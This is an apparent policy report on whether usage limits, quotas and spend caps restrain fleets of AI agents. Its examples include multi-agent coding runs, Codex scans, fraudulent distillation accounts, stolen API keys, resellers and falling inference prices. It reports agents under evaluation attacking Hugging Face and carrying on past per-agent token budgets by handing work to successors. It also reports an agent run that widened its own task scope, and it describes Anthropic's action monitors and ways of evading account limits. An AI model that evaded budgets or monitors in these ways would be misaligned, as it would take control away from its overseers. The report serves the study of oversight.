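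None of these caps appears to have affected Sumner. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he had a pre-release version of Fable 5. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, says that Anthropic's employees don't have to pay for their tokens. Sumner mentions no token or spending limit in his account.

The agents were limited by the computer they worked on. When Sumner first had them translate all 1,448 files, they began interfering with each other's changes within about two minutes. Giving each agent its own copy of the code would have filled the disk, so he made four copies and put 16 agents on each. One slow search command could still freeze the disk for minutes. Some of Bun's tests use so many resources that he capped their memory and processor time, but the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times anyway.

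Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting the workflows. When agents began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders, he added a rule for the reviewing agents, and the problem stopped a few hours later. One hope for usage limits is that they will force this kind of human attention, but Sumner, an engineer who wanted the code to work, gave it without any limit prompting him. The run ended when every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports, and Sumner merged the new code.

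This is one successful project, described by an employee of the company that sells the model. Its token counts are still useful because they show how much a large job by parallel agents uses in practice. Based on those counts, an ordinary customer on the highest standard tier could run a job of this size.

### Security scans and weekly quotas

A subscriber's quota is much smaller, and a group of agents can use it up in less than an hour. OpenAI's Codex includes a security scanner with a "deep" mode. OpenAI's *Run a deep security scan* recommends this mode for reviewing a complete repository (all of a project's code) when more running time and tokens are acceptable in return for more findings. According to *Deep Security Scan*, a copy of the scanner's instructions on a third-party site, several workers search the same code independently, each starting with its own assessment of the threats.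 The search is deliberately repeated because separate searches find different faults, but each extra worker uses roughly as many tokens as another search.

One subscriber reported that a group of agents running at once used up a weekly Codex allowance in about 44 minutes, roughly 230 times as fast as a pace that would have lasted the week. If there were ten agents, one alone would have taken a little over seven hours.

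The quota was the binding limit in this case. It capped the whole group, because every token came out of one allowance no matter how many workers ran or how they divided the job. But 44 minutes leaves little time for anyone to notice a problem, and using up the allowance also stops the subscriber's other Codex work until the quota resets or the subscriber buys more.

The subscriber's report is unconfirmed, though others have made similar complaints. *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*, a blog post, describes a user who lost a quarter of a week's credits to a 42-minute scan that never finished. Another user's scan spent more than $100, exceeding the maximum cost the user had set. This could be the overshoot that Khan reproduced with parallel agents, but the post doesn't give enough detail to tell.

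Some reports that Codex limits were running out too fast had another cause. Pulsetic, a service that tracks outages, reproduces a notice from late June 2026 in which OpenAI said its fraud and abuse systems had wrongly limited certain accounts. The effect appeared to be limited, but it means that not every such report is evidence about agents.

OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes updates that show how many workers are active and how many tokens have been used during a scan, so a user can stop it early. Interrupted deep scans can also resume, so a quota may now pause a scan instead of ending it.

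A quota also doesn't stop the work if the subscriber has paid for extra usage. *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a single overnight run rather than a parallel group. The run used the remaining 80% or more of the user's weekly allowance, then over $700 in extra credits, until it reached the user's own spending cap. The user considered the result worthless. In its own post-mortem, Codex blamed the repeated expansion of the task, from 35 file paths to 112.

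In that case, the run became more expensive once it reached the weekly quota, and it ended when it reached the spending cap. The cap brought a person back to check what the agent had done, but only after a whole night's work and $700 of spending. This gives some support to the idea that limits can force a review.

### A limit on starting agents

A provider can also limit how fast a customer starts agents, as Anthropic does with its cap of 300 creation requests a minute on Managed Agents.

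If each session takes one request, an organisation would need 13 seconds to start as many agents as Sumner used, and 100 minutes to start 30,000. The limit would slow a program that creates agents by mistake, but it caps only how fast they start. Anthropic lists no maximum number of open sessions alongside it, so a customer could keep adding agents until they reached another limit, probably on spending.

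### Anthropic's own agents

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That is 54 times as many as could run at once on Opus 5.5 at the Scale tier in the worked example.

The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 45 an hour for each running agent, compared with 360 calls an hour for the agent in the worked example. If each decision cost as much as one of those calls, the group would cost about $49,000 an hour and reach the Scale tier's monthly cap in four hours. Anthropic's real costs are unknown, but a group of this size could not run under any of the company's standard customer tiers.

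Anthropic describes monitoring in more detail than any other restraint. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. It passes about 50 of the most serious to people.

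With 30,000 agents running all week, one case goes to human review for every 100,000 agent-hours. Employees also see agents' work during their normal work. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision and does none of it fully autonomously. But these figures are not evidence that an agent has to stop after a set number of tokens until somebody renews it.

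Scarce computing capacity, or compute, must limit the group too, because the agents compete for chips with the training of new models and with customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes some figures on how the company divides its compute. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute for AI research went to safety work. Soni and Mint both report that the share was 12% for the part of the research that AI carried out. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so these figures may understate the safety share.

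These percentages describe how Anthropic used its compute in one week. They do not limit the number of agents or the tokens they may use. Anthropic says it would expect its measurements to change if companies coordinated to slow AI development. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and a possible way to bring about such a slowdown. Anthropic therefore regards a compute limit as a potential restraint on the pace of a whole company's research, not on any particular agent.

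Outsiders have little to check the company's figures against. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. METR's evaluators say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

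Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to verify a company-wide limit. Each company would log all its compute in GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and record what each job was for. It would then publish the share that went to research on more capable models. In their illustration, that share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one. They argue that companies would have strong reasons to cheat, so the basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

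Under this kind of limit, a company can't get more compute for research by starting more agents or splitting the work among them. It could still run thousands of unsupervised agents within the permitted share.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which customer limits did apply. A group that Anthropic labels GTG-1002, and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used teams of Claude Code agents to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several a second.

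That volume is small next to current allowances. Five requests a second is 300 a minute. The lowest standard API tier now allows 1,000 a minute on Anthropic's older models and 4,000 on its newest, and its $500 cap would pay for about 13,700 calls like those in the worked example. Anthropic's limits were lower in 2025, and its report does not give the allowances of the accounts involved, so the caps may have slowed the attackers at the time, but they did not stop the campaign. Anthropic ended it by banning accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation.

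A tighter cap on requests would also have affected legitimate customers. If the 64 agents that ported Bun had each made six calls a minute, like the agent in the worked example, together they would have sent more than six requests a second. A provider could not tell such legitimate work from misuse by the request rate alone.

### Limits per agent and limits per group

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Each agent had its own token budget, but the group's work continued after individual budgets ran out because new agents took it over. In an investigation published in August, METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack.

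This was a failure of per-agent limits. Such limits cap the group's total use only if the number of agents is also limited, or if an agent's work is lost when it reaches its limit.

Suppose a job needs 50 million tokens of work, and each agent may use 2.5 million. Each new agent uses 100,000 tokens to read the previous agent's notes, which leaves 2.4 million for the job. The job then takes 21 agents in succession. Halving the budget to 1.25 million raises the number of agents to 44 but adds only about 4% to the total tokens, because reading the notes still takes only a small part of each agent's budget. In general, if an agent may use *b* tokens and a handover uses *h*, each successor adds *b* − *h* tokens of work, so the group can finish a job of any size as long as *b* is larger than *h*.

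A budget shared by the group works differently. If all the agents together may use 10 million tokens, four of them use up the budget and complete less than 20% of the job. Starting a fifth agent doesn't help, because no tokens are left for it.

The example assumes that notes preserve everything a successor needs, which is optimistic. The July incident is evidence that agents can hand over unfinished work, which the experiments on run budgets did not test. The incident doesn't show how much the agents lost at each handover, or whether a budget for the whole group would have been low enough to stop the attack.

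The Codex scan illustrates a weakness of group limits. When many agents share one allowance without individual limits, a few faulty ones can use all of it, and the rest stop too. The contracts that Ye and Tan proposed combine group and individual limits, because an agent that delegates work has to share out its own budget. A successor would then draw on what was left of the original allowance instead of receiving a new one.

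Anthropic's API customers can use workspaces to set up something similar, though less precise. A customer can put all the agents for one job in a workspace and cap its tokens per minute and monthly spending. An agent that takes over from another counts towards the same caps, so a handover brings no extra tokens. The organisation's own limits still apply, even when the workspace limits add up to more. Customers can't set a separate spend limit on the default workspace, so a customer with no other workspace can cap only the whole organisation's spending.

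Any such cap covers only the agents that draw on it. Agents in the same group can get more tokens if they, or the people running them, can use a second workspace without a cap, another provider or another account. Anthropic had to ban several accounts to stop GTG-1002, and each account would have had its own allowance.

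## Many accounts, resold access and stolen keys

If a provider allows each account *L* tokens a month, somebody with *n* accounts can use *nL*. Running the agent in the worked example nonstop for a month costs about $9,400, which exceeds the Start tier's $500 cap but could be spread across 19 Start accounts. The cap restrains a user only if more accounts are hard to get.

Suppose a call costs *p* at the provider's prices, an extra account costs *a* in money and effort, and its holder can make *m* calls before the allowance runs out or the provider closes the account. Each call then costs

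*p* + *a*/*m*.

A provider can discourage extra accounts by raising *a* or lowering *m*. People who use free allowances or someone else's account pay nothing for tokens, so *a*/*m* is their only cost.

### The Sybil attack

In what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. The name comes from *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a paper from Microsoft Research, examined what it would take to prevent such attacks in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or do work for one another. A network might keep copies of a file on five computers so that one dishonest owner can't destroy it, but this protection fails if the same person controls all five.

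In Douceur's model, every message reaches all participants within a fixed time, and nobody has enough computing power to break standard encryption. Honest participants present one identity each, while dishonest ones may present several. Participants know each other only through messages, and no trusted authority vouches for anyone. Apart from these last two conditions, the model makes defense easier than it is on most real networks.

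Without an authority, participants can ask newcomers to prove that they are distinct by doing something one party could not do alone, such as solving many computational puzzles at once. They can also accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

- A dishonest party with 50 times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as 50 participants.
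- If the checks don't all happen at the same time, one party can pass as any number of participants, because it can reuse the same computer for each check.
- If a newcomer needs *q* members to vouch for it, *q* dishonest members can admit any number of fake ones.
- If members don't coordinate when they run their checks, even the weakest dishonest party can gain extra identities. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, it could gain 100.

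Douceur concluded that a network without an authority can resist the attack only if all participants have nearly equal resources, check every identity at the same time and require more participants to vouch for an identity than are dishonest or faulty. He considered these conditions unrealistic in large systems.

An AI provider is a central authority, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out an effective defence. But one person can hold several accounts, and to link them the provider has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, such as payment cards, phone numbers and identity documents. Douceur warned that outside changes can undermine this kind of reliance. If phone numbers become cheaper, for example, a phone check becomes weaker.

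His first two limits also apply to AI accounts. A rich party can afford more accounts than a poor one, whatever each account costs. A single check at sign-up is weaker than a continuing one, because the same card or document may work for the next account. A subscription fee acts as a continuing check, since someone with ten subscriptions pays ten fees every month. Pay-as-you-go API accounts have no such fee, so spare ones cost little to keep.

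### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

The largest published cases of one party using many accounts involve distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled Claude without permission, together using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

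Anthropic has since made similar accusations. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* describes a letter about the technology company Alibaba that Anthropic sent to two US senators in June 2026. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* covers a later report in which the company accuses Moonshot of passing its own customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as its own.

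The table shows the average number of exchanges per account. Its last column shows how much an account would have to cost to double the price of each exchange, assuming an exchange costs 3.6 cents, as a call does in the worked example.

| Alleged campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account | Account cost that doubles the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 | $24 |
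| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 1,150 | $42 |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 5,380 | over 23 million | about 4,300 | $156 |

The last row assumes that all of Moonshot's exchanges went through the 5,380 accounts, which the article doesn't make clear. The averages also don't show the large differences between companies. In February, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

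Each of these accounts did very little. The agent in the worked example would make 1,150 calls in just over three hours, while Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted 45 days. Across all its accounts, the campaign averaged about 444 exchanges a minute, about a ninth of the requests that a single Start account may now make on Opus 5.5. If each exchange used as many tokens as a call in the worked example, the campaign would have fitted within that account's rate limits. But it would have cost about $1 million, so the account's monthly spend limit would have stopped it.

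Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so these companies could not have bought access openly. They also needed to replace the accounts that Anthropic banned. Usage limits may still have been part of the reason for using many accounts. Anthropic observed synchronised traffic across DeepSeek's accounts and suggested that its purpose was to increase throughput, improve reliability and avoid detection.

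According to Anthropic, the companies got access through commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If each had been an ordinary Start account, their combined cap would have been $10 million a month, enough to keep about 1,060 of the worked example's agents running continuously. New accounts in the lower Evaluation tier would have had a lower cap.

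Anthropic responded by building systems to detect distillation and coordinated accounts, sharing information with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and strengthening checks on education, security research and start-up accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Later accusations suggest these measures did not end the practice, although better detection may also have exposed more of it.

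Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports export controls that it says these campaigns undermine. It describes its evidence in general terms, such as matching internet addresses and account metadata, so outsiders can't verify the figures. Second-hand reports differ on the scale. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News, puts Alibaba's total at 151 million exchanges. It adds that the campaigns used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, in which case someone else paid for part of the use.

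### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret string of characters that identifies an account to the provider. Anyone who obtains one can use the account's allowance, and the owner gets the bill.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Members collected customer credentials exposed on public websites and used them to access AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They bypassed the services' safeguards and resold access to others, who made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

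ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024. In December, the company sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, which let it seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025, it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In its amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) asked for damages and a court order against the group.

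Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group and that some members began blaming each other. It doesn't say how many tokens the group used or how much the victims lost. Someone claimed in an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers that one of the group's proxies had more than 3,500 users, but nobody has confirmed the figure.

A thief with a stolen key needs no account of their own and pays nothing for tokens, so identity checks and prices don't restrain them. The thief also gets whatever limits the key's owner has earned. A thief who runs as many of the worked example's agents as the rate limit allows could use up a Start customer's $500 cap in 21 minutes, or a Scale customer's $200,000 cap in just over a day.

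A lower cap set by the owner would limit the damage. If a developer gives each project its own key and a $200 monthly limit, a thief who steals one key can spend about $200 before the provider refuses further calls, even if nobody knows who the thief is. The project's own work would stop too, which would probably lead somebody to investigate.

### Free allowances

Many AI companies let people use their chatbots or coding tools for free, within limits. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied open-source software that turns this free access into an API for other programs. They found 513 such projects on GitHub, 93% of them created in 2026. The projects drew on 64 AI services.

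The projects contained 1,588 separate routes from a user's program to a model. Of these, 304 (19.1%) could select or rotate accounts, which lets someone with several accounts spread requests across several free allowances. The other routes may still break a provider's rules, but they don't multiply a per-account limit this way.

These figures measure how many software projects there were, not how much people used them. Half of the projects had at most one star, GitHub's measure of interest, and the ten most popular had 89% of all the stars. The search also missed some projects. When Hou and colleagues checked 100 of the roughly 4,500 candidates they had excluded, they found two that they should have included.

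A review of the terms of 62 services found that 49 restricted attempts to get around usage limits, but only 35 restricted holding several accounts or repeatedly claiming free allowances. The terms of the other 27 didn't mention extra accounts, so a per-account limit there may not be a per-person limit, even on paper.

### Buying access from a reseller

A reseller holds accounts with an AI provider and sells access to them. The reseller's customers have no accounts with the provider, so the provider can't cap, warn or ban them. It can only act against the reseller's accounts. Anthropic gave resale as one of its reasons for introducing weekly limits in 2025.

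Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", resellers that don't disclose where their access comes from and that serve countries where the original provider doesn't sell. OpenAI's API, for example, isn't directly available in China, Russia or Iran. The researchers examined code from papers at two AI conferences in 2024 and found that 21 of the 92 projects that used language models through an API used at least one shadow API. By following the web addresses in that code to other projects, they found 17 resellers, whose services appeared in 187 research papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where access to some models is restricted.

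This sample covers academic users whose code is public, so it is weak evidence about other customers or the size of the market. But regional restrictions did not stop some researchers from paying for what they believed were the restricted models.

Buyers often did not get the service they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the resellers with a method that identifies a model from its answers. Eleven failed, which suggests that the reseller had substituted another model. The method was right 96% of the time on models whose identity was known. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers, even though the answers from the resellers still matched that model's pattern.

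Price did not indicate quality. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5 but apparently supplied GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini and also seemed to supply a cheaper open model.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both) from 20 relays, services that pass requests on to a model with or without the provider's permission. They compared the relays' answers to factual and reasoning questions with answers from the official APIs. The answers differed markedly at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. At the worst relay, Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through Anthropic.

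The difference between the two price groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), and Wu and colleagues did not choose the relays at random. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model had changed category. The test can also miss a partial substitution. In simulations where a quarter of Astra's answers came from GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

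Buyers of resold access may therefore escape the provider's limits but get a weaker model, which unintentionally restrains their agents. This restraint is unreliable, since 11 of the 20 relays showed no marked difference for any model tested in the first round.

Relays can also interfere with the limits customers set for themselves. For identical requests, five of them reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. The researchers could check account balances at six relays. All six charged for the usage they reported, and at one of them that included the extra tokens. If a relay added 60,000 fresh tokens to each call in the worked example, a $50 run budget at Opus 5.5's prices would pay for about 180 calls instead of nearly 1,400.

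Four relays also returned requests to use a tool when the customer had switched tools off. Wu and colleagues didn't carry out these requests, but an agent program that trusted the relay might. None of the four did it again in the second round.

### Buying the same model from several companies

Customers can also multiply their allowances lawfully. A firm that buys Claude from Amazon and Google as well as from Anthropic has three allowances for the same model, and access to a competitor's model adds at least one more. Anthropic's and OpenAI's highest standard tiers each allow $200,000 of spending a month, so an organisation on both could spend $400,000 a month without asking for an exception.

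Buying the same model from several sellers gives a customer modest extra use compared with fraud, because each model has only a few sellers. Established customers can also ask for a higher limit, which is easier. One Scale account has the same spending allowance as 400 Start accounts.

Selling access to a model through several companies makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic says the fraudulent accounts it found were spread across its own API and other companies' clouds. Each seller would have seen only part of the traffic, which helps explain why Anthropic now shares information with cloud providers.

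### Low starting limits and linked accounts

Low limits for new accounts reduce *m*, the number of calls each account can make. They work well against somebody who wants a lot of use from a few accounts. Getting $200,000 of use a month would take 400 accounts capped at $500 each, or 4,000 capped at $50 each.

Starting limits would have done little against the distillation campaigns, which used each account lightly. At the prices in the worked example, Alibaba's alleged accounts used about $28 a month each. To slow the campaign, a starting limit would have had to be below about $28 a month, and an honest new customer running one of the example's agents would have reached it in about two hours. Such a limit would hurt a new business more than it would hurt an operator with 25,000 accounts.

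Another approach is to find accounts that belong together and apply one limit to the whole group, which reduces *nL* to *L*. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and similar prompts. But fraudulent accounts are probably a small share of the total, so even an accurate system can flag mostly innocent people.

Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent. A system that catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 23,750 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 innocent ones, so about four in five flagged accounts would be innocent. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, about three in ten flagged accounts would still be innocent. Colleagues in one office, for example, might look coordinated because they share an internet connection, a company card and a set of standard prompts. Such errors happen in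 practice, as when OpenAI wrongly limited Codex accounts in June 2026.

A provider can reduce the harm from mistaken flags by lowering the limits on flagged accounts until a person reviews them, instead of banning them immediately. This gives fraudulent accounts more time, but it lets honest customers keep working.

Linking accounts also reveals a lot about the people behind them. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic also found that a user it believed had ties to China's military had asked Moonshot's chatbot about somebody tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The user didn't know the question had gone to Anthropic. Many people would welcome these exposures, but the same methods could identify a journalist or dissident who has good reasons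 to stay anonymous.

Providers can also act against the people who sell fake accounts, which requires nothing from honest customers. In December 2023, Microsoft took legal action against Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, and shut down its websites. Sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60%. The group tried to rebuild, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit the following July. These were general Microsoft accounts, so the figure may not carry over to AI services, but it suggests that a few sellers can supply a large share of fake accounts.

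### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks more directly address the problem that Douceur described. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that only a trusted authority could eliminate such attacks completely. The authority has to ensure each person gets only one identity, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks that can be slow and expensive. It also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

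Even a perfect check would limit only the number of accounts per person. An AI company with 500 employees could open 500 accounts in their real names, and a fraudster could pay people to lend their names. Such a check would still raise the cost of an account. The distillation figures suggest that if a verified account cost $42 or more to obtain, Alibaba's alleged campaign would have cost at least twice as much per exchange. A company that expected to save years of research might still pay that much.

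The burden of identity checks falls on everyone else. Some people have no suitable documents, and others live in places whose documents the provider doesn't accept. The provider, or the firm that checks documents for it, also holds people's identities alongside their conversations, which makes any data breach worse. A sensible compromise is to require identification only for high limits, as Anthropic does for its Ultra plan. People with small allowances can then stay anonymous, and a single anonymous account can't do much.

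Personhood credentials are a proposal to reduce the loss of privacy. An issuer, perhaps a government, would give each person one digital credential, which they could use to prove to a website that they are a real person without giving their name. Each website would see a different code for the same person, so websites couldn't combine their records. A provider could then enforce one allowance per person without knowing who each person was.

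The same privacy feature would let a person get a separate allowance from every provider. Enforcing one cap across providers would require a code that all of them could recognise, which would let them track people. Somebody with credentials from three issuers could also pass as three people, credentials could be lent or sold, and people whom no issuer serves would lose access. Companies that run agents would need a different system, because they aren't individual people.

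Know-your-customer rules like those banks follow could require every seller of AI models or cloud computing to verify its business customers and find out who owns them. One provider's checks aren't enough, because a customer whom Anthropic rejects can try a cloud platform. Checking ownership could help expose resellers that use shell companies. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic accused MiniMax of selling access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through an undisclosed shell company.

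The rules would be hard to enforce against resellers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues found, and four of the 17 had closed by the time they finished their paper. Duties on the large companies that supply resellers would be easier to enforce. But checking each customer costs money, and these companies might respond by refusing small or foreign businesses that bring in little revenue.

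### Who the limits restrain

Limits restrain casual users most. They usually have one account in their own name, pay for it themselves and stop or upgrade when they reach the limit. For a subscriber, a second account costs as much as the first. The burden of measures against evasion also falls mostly on casual users, because they outnumber fraudulent users and are less able to contest a wrong decision.

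Price is the main restraint on well-funded organisations. A legitimate company can negotiate higher limits or buy from several sellers, so the standard caps at most delay it. Companies that the provider refuses to serve have to use fraudulent accounts or resellers, and may lose that access at any time. If Anthropic's figures are right, such companies still obtained tens of millions of exchanges.

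Criminals who use stolen keys don't pay for tokens or accounts, and they avoid identity checks. Their total usage is limited to what the keys' owners are allowed to spend, so it depends on how many keys they can steal and how many of the owners set a low cap.

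## What cheaper inference and open models do to a fixed limit

Thieves and resellers evade a spending cap. A customer who keeps to the rules can also get more out of the same cap each year, because the cost of inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it) changes while the cap stays where the provider set it. For any spend limit,

agent-hours = spend limit / (price per token × tokens per agent-hour).

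The agent in the worked example uses about 21.8 million tokens an hour on Opus 5.5, at an average price of 60 cents per million. That comes to $13.10 an hour, so Anthropic's $200,000 Scale cap is enough to run about 21 such agents all month. If the average price halved, the cap would cover about 42. If each agent then used twice as many tokens, the cap would cover about 21 again.

Prices and token use often move in opposite directions. Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often need more steps, so a customer who buys cheaper tokens and sets harder tasks may spend as much as before.

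### How fast prices fall

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token of matching various past scores had fallen on six benchmarks over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other milestones, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest drops had all come in the latest year, and Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

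Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead of single tokens. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used by the lowest price any host charged at the time, taken from archived web pages. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for software tasks was 4.7-fold a year, but it rests on 13 data points, too few to rule out that the cost did not fall.

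Emberson and Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching each benchmark score with any model, reasoning setting or token budget. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, which summarises their work, this cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, from 2023 on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a separate study from the TraceLab logs of Zhu and colleagues, estimates a much slower fall in prices. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a token changed for a model of constant capability. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). The whole fall came in 2025, and the estimated price was flat from January to July 2026.

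| What the estimate prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| A token from the cheapest model that reaches a set score | Three years to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| The cheapest way of reaching a set score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| A whole benchmark run at a set score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| A token, across all models on sale, at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

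Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, which would matter most for a spending cap. Zhu reported a result in the August version of the paper but withdrew it in the November version. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and all the resulting estimates are consistent with either a rise or a fall in price. They don't contradict Emberson and Roodman, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold figure.

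### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because one measures the price of tokens and the other measures the cost of getting work done. Recent models use more tokens per answer, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their rate is lower than Epoch AI's from 2025. Their data also start later, so they miss any unusually fast early changes.

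How fast prices fall also depends heavily on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by GPQA Diamond score and found that the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. In Zhu's data, the decline at the low end is similar. Among models better than the January 2025 median, the price of the cheapest token fell 37% a year, about 1.6-fold. The price of a new capability seems to fall quickly at first and more slowly once the capability is common.

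Zhu's headline index also covers every model on sale, while the other three follow the cheapest. The broad index is probably better for predicting a typical company's bill, but the cheapest model matters more for judging how well limits restrain AI use, because someone who wants to do a particular harmful job needs only one model that can do it.

All four estimates depend on benchmarks, whose answers may have leaked into the training data of newer models. Zhu could test nine benchmarks for this, and six behaved differently for newer models, as expected if answers had leaked. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of models but reduced the estimated price fall from 40% a year to about 29%. This difference could be due to chance under Zhu's main method, but two other methods gave a larger and clearer one. The price of useful work may therefore be falling at a slower rate than any of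 the headline figures.

### The same cap a year later

How much a fixed cap loosens depends on what the customer does. The table starts with the 21 agents a customer can run under Anthropic's Scale cap and assumes that the cost of an agent-hour changes at each estimated rate.

| What the customer does for a year | Change in cost | Agents the $200,000 cap keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with the same model | Down 7% | about 23 |
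| Moves to newer models of equal capability, at Zhu's rate | Down 40% | about 35 |
| Moves to the cheapest model of equal capability, at Gundlach and colleagues' rates | Down 5- to 10-fold | about 106 to 212 |
| Does the same, at Emberson and Roodman's rate | Down 13-fold | about 276 |
| Always buys the best-scoring model | Up 3- to 18-fold | about 7 to 1 |

A customer who never switches models gains very little, because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. The savings come from new models that do the same work for less. If the price of the same work fell tenfold each year, the spend limit could pay for the 555 agents that the rate limit allows after about 17 months, and would then stop being the binding limit. If the price fell fivefold each year, this would take about two years.

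These figures may overstate what happens at one company, because the cheapest model of a given capability often comes from a competitor, and a cap at Anthropic loosens only as fast as Anthropic's own cheaper models improve. But price indices can also miss savings that matter to agents. Zhu's index uses list prices for input and output and leaves out caching. Opus 5.5 charges a twentieth of its input price for cached text, which puts the worked example at $13.10 an hour. At the usual tenth, it would cost $17.21.

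Providers have also raised the caps. Anthropic's highest standard cap rose 40-fold between October 2025 and late 2026. If the price of a fixed capability fell 5- to 10-fold over about the same period, the cap now pays for 200 to 400 times as much work at that capability. Even at Zhu's slower rate, it pays for nearly 70 times as much.

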